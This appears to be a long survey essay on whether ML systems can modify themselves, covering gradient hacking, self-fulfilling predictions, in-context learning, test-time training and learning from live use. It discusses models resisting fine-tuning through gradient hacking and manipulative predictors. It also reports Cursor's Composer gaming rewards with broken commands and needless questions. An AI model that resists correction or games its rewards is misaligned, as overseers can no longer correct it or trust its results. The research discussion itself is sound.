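People who have tried to build a gradient hacker have had little success. The Conjecture essay came from failed attempts to construct one by hand. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a long group discussion that produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. A commenter on Hubinger's essay described training a network to misread one handwritten digit as another while keeping the gradients on those digits at zero. Further training on correct labels fixed the error anyway, though the commenter had not tried very hard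 to prevent this.

The forum essay *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues that a model should find it harder than developers do to make itself resist later fine-tuning. Developers can use a method called TAR, which optimises the weights directly for resistance, with full control over the optimizer and the data. Even so, TAR doesn't seem to find weights that resist. The essay notes a gap in this argument, because TAR starts from a finished model, whereas a mesa-optimizer might form earlier in training.

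These failures are weak evidence about what a far more capable model could do. The argument that a model must sacrifice some training performance to protect itself from updates is harder to rebut, although it becomes weaker once training has nearly stopped improving the model.

### Incentives to change the data

A model might also influence its updates by changing the part of the world that its data come from. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give the example of a system that recommends news articles. The system can become more accurate by getting better at predicting its users' clicks, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. A measure of accuracy rewards both, so Krueger and colleagues asked which learning algorithms would pick up the second method.

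In their simplest test, a learner makes two predictions at each step. The best prediction for both targets is 0, but predicting more than 0.5 for one target makes the other less noisy at the next step. A bad prediction now therefore lowers the loss later. Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies their settings. With large populations, the learners often made the bad prediction, even though nobody had changed the loss. The outer loop compared learners after the loss had fallen, so it kept the ones that had happened to cause the drop.

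A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The researchers set the learners to maximise only the current reward, which should lead them to defect. A basic reinforcement learner defected when there was no outer loop, but learners often cooperated with population-based training.

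Even without an outer loop, a learner using Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it was often also receiving the reward for having cooperated before. This inflated its estimate of the value of cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender over 20 runs. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This happened only among learners with an accuracy above 60%, so the problem may not appear in weak learners. The simulation was designed so that users' interests drift under any recommender. It is therefore evidence that an outer loop can increase the drift, but not that real recommenders behave this way.

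To fix this, the researchers rotated learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner's investment would benefit the next learner. This brought results in the two small tests close to normal in most settings but did not work well for the recommender.

### Can a pure predictor become manipulative?

A model pretrained on a fixed corpus has no opportunity to do any of this. That could change once people start acting on its predictions. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Steven Byrnes proposed that self-supervised systems could, under certain constraints, become safe "oracles" that answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (Byrnes, 2019) then examined how this might fail. A predictor might start giving manipulative answers instead of plain predictions if it operates in an interactive setting and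 its model of the world comes to include the interaction.

In the discussion under *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, a commenter objected that training would discourage manipulative predictions. A startling message such as "Help I'm stuck in a GPU Factory" might make later text easier to predict, but it is a poor prediction of the current text, so gradient descent makes it less likely.

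That answers the worry about predictions that are wrong when made, but self-fulfilling predictions are harder to deal with because they turn out to be right. Suppose a model forecasts whether banks will fail, and customers read the forecasts. If a forecast is above 50%, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Otherwise it fails 10% of the time. Forecasts of 10% and 99% would both be accurate. If the model starts by forecasting 60%, nearly every bank fails, and training on those outcomes pushes the forecast up towards 99%, even if the model has no incentive to manipulate anyone.

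If the model starts with a forecast of 10%, gradient descent leaves the forecast there, even though a forecast of 99% would cut the average loss from 0.33 to 0.06. The gradient is calculated with each outcome held fixed, so it leaves out the forecast's effect on the outcome. An outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments would include that effect. If developers ran many copies of the model, each making forecasts for a different set of banks, and kept the copies with the lowest loss, they would keep the ones whose forecasts caused bank runs.

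## Does learning from a prompt count as self-modification?

Once training ends, a language model's weights stay fixed, but its behaviour still depends on what it reads. Given the lines "sea: mer", "bread: pain" and "dog:", a model will probably continue with "chien", even though the prompt doesn't mention French. Researchers call this ability to adapt to examples in the prompt "in-context learning".

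In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested how well GPT-3, an early large language model, could learn tasks from a prompt. They gave it no examples of a task, one example, or as many as would fit in its context window, typically 10 to 100. Across 42 benchmarks, scores with no examples rose with model size, and scores with many examples rose faster. The researchers did not update the models' weights during these tests.

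### Where the ability comes from

Nobody designed GPT-3 to learn from prompts. A plausible explanation for this ability is that ordinary text is full of lists, tables and repeated formats in which earlier items help to predict later ones. Weights that exploit these patterns lower the loss, so gradient descent favours them.

Models can also learn from prompts that aren't in human language. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) studied Evo2, a model trained mostly to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence. They wrote 100 rules for turning one string of eight bits into another, such as reversing it, and encoded the bits as DNA letters. After one example of a rule, Evo2 did far worse than a program that always guesses the most common answer. But each doubling of the number of examples raised its accuracy by a roughly constant amount,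 and the Qwen3 language models improved in the same way when the bits were written as digits.

Next-word training doesn't always produce or preserve the ability to learn from a prompt. According to *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, the ability appears when the training data have certain statistical properties, and further training can weaken it. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) suggests why, in models trained on a fixed set of tasks. The best strategy for such a model is to treat every prompt as one of its training tasks, which would make it useless on new ones. The paper argues that models handle new tasks anyway because they pass through a general solution before memorising the training tasks.

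### How attention can carry out a gradient step

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each token produces a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. Attention multiplies the current token's query by each earlier token's key to get a score, then adds up the values in proportion to their scores. Standard attention first puts the scores through a softmax. Linear attention leaves that step out:

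output = sum of (query × key) × value

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) show that this formula can reproduce one step of gradient descent. Suppose a prompt contains pairs of numbers (x, y) and then a new input, q, whose y is missing. An ordinary learning program could fit the rule y = wx by reducing half the summed squared error:

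L(w) = ½ Σ (wx − y)²

The slope of this loss is Σ (wx − y)x. If w starts at 0, the slope is −Σ xy, so one step at learning rate η gives

new w = η Σ xy

and the prediction for q is

new w × q = η Σ (q × x) × y

The right-hand side is linear attention, with q as the query, each x as a key, each y as a value, and η as a constant built into the layer's weights.

With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a learning rate of 0.1 and a new input of 3, gradient descent and linear attention both give 3. For gradient descent, the slope is −(1×2 + 2×4) = −10, so the weight goes from 0 to 1.0 and the prediction is 1.0 × 3 = 3. For linear attention, the scores are 3×1 = 3 and 3×2 = 6, so the output is 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3.

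The pairs follow the rule y = 2x, so the right answer is 6, and one step predicts 3. A second layer can take another step using the errors that remain after the first. A weight of 1.0 predicts 1 for the first target and 2 for the second, leaving errors of 1 and 2. The second layer adds 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5, which raises the prediction to 4.5. Two steps of ordinary gradient descent also give 4.5.

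The learning program stores w and overwrites it, first with 1.0 and then with 1.5. The attention layers adjust the data instead and never need to store w. The prompt doesn't change the weights that produce the queries, keys and values and set the 0.1.

### Do trained models work this way?

The derivation shows that a transformer could learn from a prompt by gradient descent. To find out whether any do, researchers first trained small transformers from scratch on problems like the one above.

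In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 9.5 million weights on prompts that each used a different linear function. On new functions, its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, and memorised training functions could not explain the result. The model had learned to fit functions from examples, but the experiment did not show how.

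*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared models like this with textbook methods. One-layer models were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Models with two to four layers behaved more like ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and those with eight or more matched least squares, which finds the best-fitting weights exactly. The researchers also trained small networks, called probes, to read the internal activity of a 16-layer model. From around layer 12, a probe could recover the least-squares weights for the examples in the prompt. The model had apparently fitted a smaller model to those examples and held it in its internal activity.

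Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on regression problems and compared its weights with ones they had constructed by hand. Apart from a difference in scale, the two sets were close, and averaging them gave the same loss as either set alone. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent and matched an improved version of it. The match was worse with standard softmax attention. The construction also needs each x and its y in one token, but real text separates them. A two-layer model handled this by using its first layer to combine neighbouring tokens and its second to take a gradient step.

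That is good evidence for one-layer linear models, and *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that such a layer can do no better than one step of gradient descent in this setting. Larger models may use other algorithms, even for simple regression. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) finds that trained transformers converge faster than gradient descent would. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), a model trained to give the least-squares answer used the exact formula rather than gradient descent.

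### The objection from real language models

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued that in-context learning in GPT models is "implicit finetuning", in which attention applies gradient-like updates computed from the examples in the prompt. They reported that in-context learning behaved much like explicit fine-tuning on real tasks.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) disagree. They point out that the regression experiments trained models specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models acquire the ability from ordinary text. The hand-built weights are also very different from real ones. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, and the actual matrices have far fewer zeros.

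Another problem is that the order of examples in a prompt can change a language model's predictions, while gradient descent on a whole batch never depends on order. In the worked example, 2×3 + 4×6 gives the same total whichever pair comes first. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, offers a partial answer. If each token can see only the tokens before it, as in a language model, the construction becomes a version of gradient descent that takes examples one at a time and can therefore depend on their order. But when Shen and colleagues put eight examples in ten different orders, LLaMA-7B's predictions varied considerably more than they did after fine-tuning with one-at-a-time methods.

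Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the same examples it had seen in prompts usually gave lower accuracy than prompting, and the fine-tuned model favoured different words. With 8 examples, fine-tuned accuracy on four datasets was between 36% and 49%. Reaching 65–75%, comparable to what prompts achieved with a few examples, took 512.

This rules out the simple claim that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning on the same examples, but the large model could still be doing something like gradient descent on a small model inside it. Shen and colleagues tested two likely locations for such a model but could not search every subset of the weights, and they call the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis.

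Later work has mostly added to the doubts. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled parts of the attention mechanism in 12 language models and found that learning from a few examples depended mainly on "function vector" heads, which compute a compact code for the task. So a model that reads "sea: mer" may be mostly recognising a task it already knows, translation into French, rather than learning a new one. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments by Hill and colleagues in which transformers trained on regression failed when the prompts came from a different distribution than the training data. A model running least squares should not fail this way. Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, argue that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but doesn't amount to an independent symbolic algorithm. *Beyond the Black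 Box* still lists the mechanism as an open question.

### Rewriting a prompt as a weight change

Another result seems to link learning from a prompt to changes in the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that a transformer given a prompt produces output identical to that of a transformer with slightly different weights and no prompt.

After attention, a transformer passes its result to a small feed-forward network, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output for the current token without the examples, and a + d the output with them. The network then computes W(a + d). It would get the same answer from a alone if W changed by an amount ΔW such that ΔW a = W d. The smallest change that works is

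ΔW = (W d) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. This is a rank-1 change, which means that one column and one row of numbers determine the whole matrix.

Suppose W, a and d are single numbers instead of matrices, with W = 2, a = 1 and d = 0.5. With the prompt, the network computes 2 × (1 + 0.5) = 3. Without the prompt, a weight of 3 would give the same answer, since 3 × 1 = 3.

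The equivalence is exact and doesn't need linear attention. Dherin and colleagues checked it in a 10-layer transformer, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for the design used in Google's Gemma models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the original result to every position in the text and to later layers, but tests it only on linear regression.

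But the computer never makes this weight change, which is why Dherin and colleagues call it "implicit". The change belongs to a different computation that would have given the same output. Similarly, a calculator that multiplies 3 by 4 gives the same answer as a machine built to multiply everything by 3, but typing a 3 doesn't rebuild the calculator. Some systems do write new weights during use, including those tested in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026).

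The implicit change also depends on which token the model is processing. If another token has a = 2 and the same d, the network computes 2 × 2.5 = 5, and the equivalent weight is 2.5 instead of 3. In general, no single new set of weights reproduces the prompt's effect. Dherin and colleagues did approximate it in a one-layer model by fitting a fixed patch to as many as 100 different inputs. Installing such a patch would change the weights permanently, but the researchers computed it with a separate procedure.

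The equivalence also doesn't show that any learning has taken place, since it holds for a network with random weights and for a prompt with no examples. Dherin and colleagues also write the sequence of implicit changes as gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this works for any sequence of changes, given a suitable choice of loss at each step. Their better evidence is an experiment on linear regression, in which the implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as those from real fine-tuning and reduced the error in a similar way.

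### Applying the four tests

The table applies the four tests from earlier to a prompt on its own and to a model that saves notes and reads them later.

| Case | What changes | Who selects it | Does it last? | Alters later learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in a prompt | Activity inside the network | Usually the user, who picks the examples | Until the context ends | Only within that context |
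| Notes that a model saves | A file outside the network | The model, if developers let it choose what to write | Until somebody deletes or replaces them | It can |

There is a reasonable case for calling the first row self-modification. *Nested Learning* (2025) defines in-context learning as a model's ability "to adapt itself to and learn from a given context". If Akyürek and colleagues' probe results are right, some models compute a set of weights from the examples and then use it. A computer stores those weights in much the same way as any other numbers. Earlier examples also affect what the model does with later ones. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) studies prompts containing several tasks that can help or interfere with one another.

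A model can supply some of the examples in its prompt. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) analyses a method in which a language model improves its answers by rereading its earlier attempts and their scores. The paper shows that attention can imitate a simple form of reinforcement learning in this setting, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

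Learning from a prompt probably doesn't count as self-modification, because self-modification requires a lasting change and the change a prompt makes disappears with the context. Without that requirement, a program that keeps a running total would be modifying itself every time it read a number. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* argues that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning. That seems right, but a system can learn something without changing itself in a lasting way.

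The model also can't change its learning procedure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the algorithm as "shaped by the distribution on which it was learned". Suppose training has built a learning rate of 0.1 into the attention layer from the worked example, and a user gives it the pairs (4, 8) and (6, 12). These follow the same rule, y = 2x, but the step is now far too big. The implied weight is 0.1 × (4×8 + 6×12) = 10.4, so for an input of 3 the layer predicts 31.2 instead of 6. A developer would lower the learning rate, but the layer can't do so because the 0.1 is in its stored weights. A deeper network could correct for large inputs, but only if it had learned to during training.

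### Saved notes

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model can keep what it learned from one prompt if the next prompt includes earlier results. A program can do this by letting the model write to a file and loading that file when a new session starts.

Suppose a model works out the rule from (1, 2) and (2, 4) and saves the note "double the input" to a file. The next day the program running the model loads the note into the prompt, and the model answers 6 for an input of 3, even though the prompt doesn't include the pairs. Its weights have not changed. The improvement is lost if somebody deletes the file, and another model can gain it by loading a copy.

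Whether this is self-modification depends on what counts as the system. The network itself has not changed, but a system made up of the network, the file and the program that loads it has made a lasting change to itself. If the model selected what to write, then the system also selected the change. If the program saves every conversation, a fixed rule set by the developer determined the change instead.

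Notes can also affect later learning. A note such as "the answer was 6" only stores a fact, but "test a rule on a third example before trusting it" could change how the system learns from then on. That would revise part of the learning procedure without changing any weights, although the fixed weights still determine how well the model understands and follows the advice. Bad notes also persist. If a model has seen only the pair (1, 2), it might save the rule "add 1", and every later session that loads the note will start with the wrong rule.

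## What changes when self-supervised training continues during use?

A prompt or a saved note doesn't change a model's weights, but developers could keep training the model while people use it. The next-word loss needs no labels, so a program can compute it from whatever text the model is processing and use the result to update the weights.

### Dynamic evaluation

Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, tried this with recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a fixed-size set of numbers, called the hidden state, from each word to the next. A blog summary, *Recurrent Neural Network based language model* (2018), explains that their "dynamic" model went on training during the test, in a single pass at a fixed learning rate of 0.1. Researchers now call the method dynamic evaluation. It repeats three steps:

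1. The model predicts the next stretch of text, and the program records the loss.
2. The program takes a gradient step on that loss.
3. The model moves on to the following stretch with its new weights.

Because scoring comes before the update, the model gets no credit for text it has already trained on.

In the toy model with the words "tea", "milk" and "rain", updating during use can improve or worsen predictions. Suppose a document contains "tea" three times in a row, and the program takes one step at a learning rate of 0.3 after each. The losses are 1.10, 0.91 and 0.76, whereas a frozen model's loss would be 1.10 every time. But if the fourth word is "milk", the updated model's loss is 1.45, and the frozen model's is still 1.10.

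Researchers often report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) set a new record on a standard test of recurrent networks. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) applied dynamic evaluation to transformers and lowered perplexity on one benchmark from 18.3 to 16.4. The gains were smaller than on weaker models, probably because transformers already pick up more of the repetition in a text without updates.

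In *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (2024), Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues tested models with 150 million to 1 billion weights on a sequence of 100 old books totaling 11.8 million tokens. The models had already trained on web text and on other books from the same period.

| Weights during the test | Average loss per token |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.26 |
| Updated throughout | 2.23 |
| Updated, but reset at the start of each book | 2.20 |

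Throwing the updates away after each book worked better than keeping them. The model that kept its updates had specialised in earlier books, and it often did worse than the fixed model at the start of a new one.

Rannen-Triki and colleagues describe the updated weights as "memory in weights", a possible substitute for a longer context window. When the test books were very unlike the training data, a 512-token window with weight updates made better use of computing power than a 2,048-token window. After enough training on similar books, the longer window did better. They expect weights to store style and topic well, and context to store details well.

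Recent models seem to fit that division. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, a model with 1.7 billion weights had a loss of 3.093 on a set of books when it could see 2,000 tokens, and 3.091 when it could see 32,000. Updating its weights while using the shorter window lowered the loss to 2.922. But on one retrieval test, a related model with 4 billion weights could not look anything up in its updated weights. It scored 0.84 with the whole document in view and 0.32 with only the end in view. When it updated its weights on the whole document first and then saw only the end, it scored 0.31.

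The updates also take computing time. *Meta-Learning Fast Weight Language Models* (Clark, Guu and colleagues, 2022) reports that dynamic evaluation takes more than three times as much computing time as ordinary use. The 2026 experiments cut this to about 1.3 to 1.5 times by updating only some of the weights in the last quarter of the network, once every 128 tokens.

### Test-time training on images

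An image classifier has no next word to predict. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, gave it a second task whose answers come free, which was to work out how far a program had rotated the picture. Their network has shared lower layers and two branches, one that names the object and one that names the rotation. Ordinary training uses both tasks. Then, for each new picture:

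1. The program makes copies of the picture with random crops and flips, and rotates them by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
2. It takes ten gradient steps on the rotation loss, which adjust the shared layers.
3. The network names the object, using the adjusted layers.
4. The program discards the adjustments.

An online version takes only one gradient step on each picture and skips the last step, so the adjustments build up from picture to picture. Sun and colleagues compared both versions with fixed networks on video frames, where classifiers trained on still photographs tend to perform poorly.

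| Method | Accuracy on seven kinds of object |
|---|---|
| Trained to name objects only, then fixed | 41.4% |
| Trained on both tasks, then fixed | 42.4% |
| Test-time training, adjustments discarded | 45.2% |
| Test-time training, adjustments kept | 45.4% |

For several kinds of damage to photographs, such as noise or blur, the online version was more than three times as accurate as the ordinary classifier, and it lost only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on undamaged photographs.

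Learning to spot rotations helps a model name objects only if similar changes to the shared weights reduce the loss on both tasks. One can check this by multiplying each weight's slope for one task by its slope for the other and adding the products. If two shared weights have slopes of 1 and 2 for naming and 2 and 1 for rotation, the sum is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, so a step on the rotation loss at a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the naming loss by about 0.04. If the rotation slopes were 2 and −2, the sum would be −2, and the same step would raise the naming loss by about 0.02. In the video test, test-time training raised accuracy on ships from 66.7% to 77.8% but did not improve it on aeroplanes, where rotation is a less meaningful clue.

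### Layers that train as they read

A recurrent network compresses everything it has processed into a hidden state of fixed size. Attention instead keeps every earlier token, but it has to scan them all, so each new token takes more computation than the last. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for a better way to compress text. Pretraining already compresses a huge amount of text into a network's weights, so they made the hidden state a small model that trains on the text as it arrives.

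In the simplest version, the small model is a matrix, W. Learned matrices turn each token into a key, a value and a query, as in attention. The layer then practises predicting the value from the key:

loss = ‖W × key − value‖²

new W = W − η × slope of the loss

output = new W × query

Suppose these are all single numbers, W starts at 0, and η is 0.25. A token with key 1 and value 2 gives a slope of 2 × (0 − 2) × 1 = −4, so W becomes 1, and a query of 1 returns 1. If another token has the same key and value, W becomes 1.5, and the same query returns 1.5, which is closer to 2.

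The model learns in two loops. The inner loop changes W while the model reads. The outer loop is ordinary training, which happens beforehand and works by lowering the usual next-word loss. It sets the starting value of W and everything else, including the matrices that produce the keys, values and queries.

If the program computes every slope at the starting value W = 0, this layer reduces to linear attention, as in the earlier derivation. The layer improves on linear attention when later slopes depend on earlier updates. In a model with 125 million weights, Sun and colleagues lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35 by updating after every 16 tokens instead of computing all the slopes at the start of a 2,048-token text.

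They trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. On short texts, the new layers performed about as well as Mamba, a popular recurrent design. On long texts, the new layers' predictions kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, while Mamba's stopped improving after 16,000. The main problem was speed, especially when the small model was a two-layer network instead of a matrix, because the hardware had to keep moving its weights in and out of memory.

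### Preparing the starting weights

Ordinary training optimizes a model's weights to predict well without further updates, but dynamic evaluation keeps updating them during use. A different set of weights may be a better starting point for those updates.

A model with one weight, w, might train on two equally common kinds of document, with losses of w² and 4(w − 3)². Ordinary training settles at w = 2.4, which gives the lowest average loss. But if the model will take one gradient step on each document, at a learning rate of 0.1, before it is scored, a different starting weight is better. The second loss is steeper, so the step removes 80% of the error on that kind of document but only 20% on the first kind. The model should therefore start close to 0, the best value for the first kind, and rely on the update to reduce the error on the second.

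| Starting weight | Average loss before the update | Average loss after it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.87 |
| 0.6 | 11.7 | 0.58 |

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, train the starting weights, W₀, with this in mind. The inner loop runs on every document, one chunk at a time:

W₁ = W₀ − η × average slope on chunk 1, computed at W₀

W₂ = W₁ − η × average slope on chunk 2, computed at W₁

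The outer loop runs only during training. It adds up the loss on chunk 1 with W₀, on chunk 2 with W₁, on chunk 3 with W₂ and so on, and adjusts W₀ to lower the total. This requires computing how a change in W₀ would affect every later update, which means taking gradients of gradients.

The largest model tested has 3 billion weights and reads up to 128,000 tokens in chunks of 1,000. Its attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so it can use older text only through the updated weights, which are in the last quarter of the network. At every length tested, it had a slightly lower loss than a model with full attention, and it processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times faster. Mamba 2 and another recurrent design did worse relative to full attention as the texts got longer.

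Much of that advantage appears in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model has made any updates, so not all of it comes from learning during use. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights do well there because they only have to suit the current chunk, while a fixed model's weights have to suit the whole text. Later on, the two models perform nearly equally, even though the one that trains during use can look back only 8,000 tokens.

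Exact recall is very poor, however. The researchers hid a short string in a long text and asked each model to find it. These are the scores at 128,000 tokens:

| Hidden item | Full attention | 8,000-token window | Window plus updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Number | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Long random identifier | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The updates did not help the model retain a random string from a book. Such a string does little to help predict the rest of the text, so the updates are unlikely to preserve it. Training was also 3.4 times slower than for an ordinary transformer on 8,000-token texts, which matters because most pretraining uses short texts.

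Developers can also add these updates to an existing model. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, took a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights and let one matrix in some of its feed-forward layers change during use. After each chunk, the program adds a term to that matrix linking the network's activity at each token to the tokens that came next. When similar activity recurs, the matrix raises the scores of the tokens that followed last time. The model needed about 35 billion tokens of further training to use the updates, and a comparison model without them received the same training.

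| Text length | Score without updates | Score with updates |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 96.6 | 96.1 |
| 64,000 tokens | 74.3 | 78.7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| 256,000 tokens | 41.7 | 43.9 |

The scores are from RULER, a benchmark that includes retrieval tasks. These gains are modest, and the model could still use full attention. Feng and colleagues found stronger evidence in a model they trained from scratch with windowed attention, whose score on 8,000-token texts rose from 9.9 to 26.8. Updated weights can apparently hold some retrievable detail if training prepares the model for it, perhaps because this update links each token directly to the tokens that follow it. Researchers are still changing the method. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses a different target for the updates, and *Select-TTT* (2026) makes them selective, depending on the query.

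### Catastrophic forgetting

When a model trains on new text, each update is calculated without regard to how it affects the model's predictions on old text. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, catastrophic forgetting, as a well-known problem in which a model's original abilities collapse as it learns new ones.

Researchers measure forgetting as the drop in a model's score on old tasks after it learns something new. In the standard setup for continual learning, they update the model on each new batch of data and then test it on all the material up to that point.

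In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, one gradient step on a new fact was too little for the model to recall it. After 20 passes over each fact, the model could complete the original sentence every time but answered only half of the rephrased questions. Training it on 30 facts this way cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 0.865 to 0.485. Some of that drop occurred because the model often left out the marker that the scoring program looks for, but more lenient scoring still showed a fall from 0.86 to 0.72. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the damage.

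The size of the weight change does not reliably predict the harm. In the same work, a larger change to the weights of a similar model lowered its GSM8K score by at most 1.5 points. That update trained the model to make the judgments it would make with a certain rule in its prompt, rather than to repeat a sentence.

Resetting the weights after each document prevents forgetting from building up, but it also erases what the model learned. Tandon and colleagues add a second feed-forward layer to each block whose weights change, and keep that layer fixed to preserve knowledge from pretraining. Behrouz and colleagues update different layers at different rates, and periodically transfer what the fast layers have learned into newly activated weights in slower ones. A later "dreaming" phase trains the model on data it generated.

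Forgetting can also be useful. On damaged photographs, the online image classifier usually beat another method that had trained on all the unlabelled test pictures in advance. Sun and colleagues think this is because the other method also had to work on clean pictures, while theirs could forget those and specialise in damaged ones.

### Products that learn from use

Most providers keep the weights fixed once a model is in use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that if user feedback changed the weights directly, hostile users could easily teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would eventually make it forget its training. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* adds concerns about privacy, auditing and undoing bad updates. Providers also usually serve many users from one copy of the weights, so an update for one person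 would affect everyone unless the provider stored separate weights for each.

The best-documented exceptions come from Cursor, a coding company that retrains its models on what users do with them. Cursor reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab, its autocomplete model, and collect the data for the next training step. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

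In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor described a similar system for its coding agent, Composer. The company can produce a new version every five hours. According to a summary by daily.dev, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned to earn rewards without doing better work, by issuing broken commands to avoid a penalty and asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits.

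These systems learn from rewards rather than a self-supervised loss, and their weights change only when the company releases a new version. Evidence for other products is thinner. ZenML's *LLMOps database* summarises a loop at Shopify that trains models on experience from live use. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) is a product announcement for a continual learning feature that the company MVTec offers for factory cameras. It is evidence that the feature is for sale, but not of how well it works.

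### Who decides what changes?

| Case | What changes | Who selects it | Does it last? | Alters later learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic evaluation with resets | Weights | A fixed rule | Until the document ends | Only the starting point |
| Online test-time training on images | Weights in the shared layers | A fixed rule | Yes | Only the starting point |
| End-to-end test-time training | Some feed-forward weights | A fixed rule, from starting weights that training prepared | Until the document ends | Only the starting point |
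| Cursor's Composer | Weights | Cursor's training system, using rewards from user behaviour | Until the next version | Only the starting point |

The online image classifier has the best claim to self-modification, because the program that computes its updates is part of the system in use and the changes last. But people chose the rotation task, the update rule and when each update happens, and the program would apply the same rule even if updating on a picture made the classifier worse, so its claim is only about as good as that of the spreadsheet macro that keeps refitting a line to sales figures.

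In layers that train as they read, it isn't clear that the changing numbers should be called weights. Sun and colleagues call these numbers, W, a hidden state. In its simplest form, the layer is the same as linear attention, which few people would describe as rewriting itself.

These layers have a little more influence over their updates than the other systems in the table. Each layer's learning rate is a fixed maximum multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token, so it can learn a lot from one token and almost nothing from the next. During training, the outer loop set the weights that produce that number, and nothing the model reads afterwards can change them.

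## Can a network learn its own update rule?

In the test-time-training layers of the previous section, an outer loop set the weights that produced the keys, values and learning rates, and those weights stayed fixed while the model read its input. A network could instead update those weights too as it reads, so that each update affects how it makes the next one.

This idea grew out of fast weight programmers, in which a slow network writes the weights of a fast one as input arrives. The slow network's own weights stay fixed after training, and if a third network is added to rewrite them, that network's weights are fixed instead. Jürgen Schmidhuber's solution was a single network that can rewrite its own weights, including the ones that do the rewriting.

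### A network that addresses its own connections

Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, gives every connection in a network a binary address. Ten binary digits are enough for 1,000 connections, so ten output units can point to any one of them. The network uses one group of outputs to choose a weight to read, and the weight's value arrives at a special input unit one step later. It uses another group to choose a weight to change, and one more output, Δ, sets the size of the change:

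new w = w + Δ × g(distance between w's address and the chosen address)

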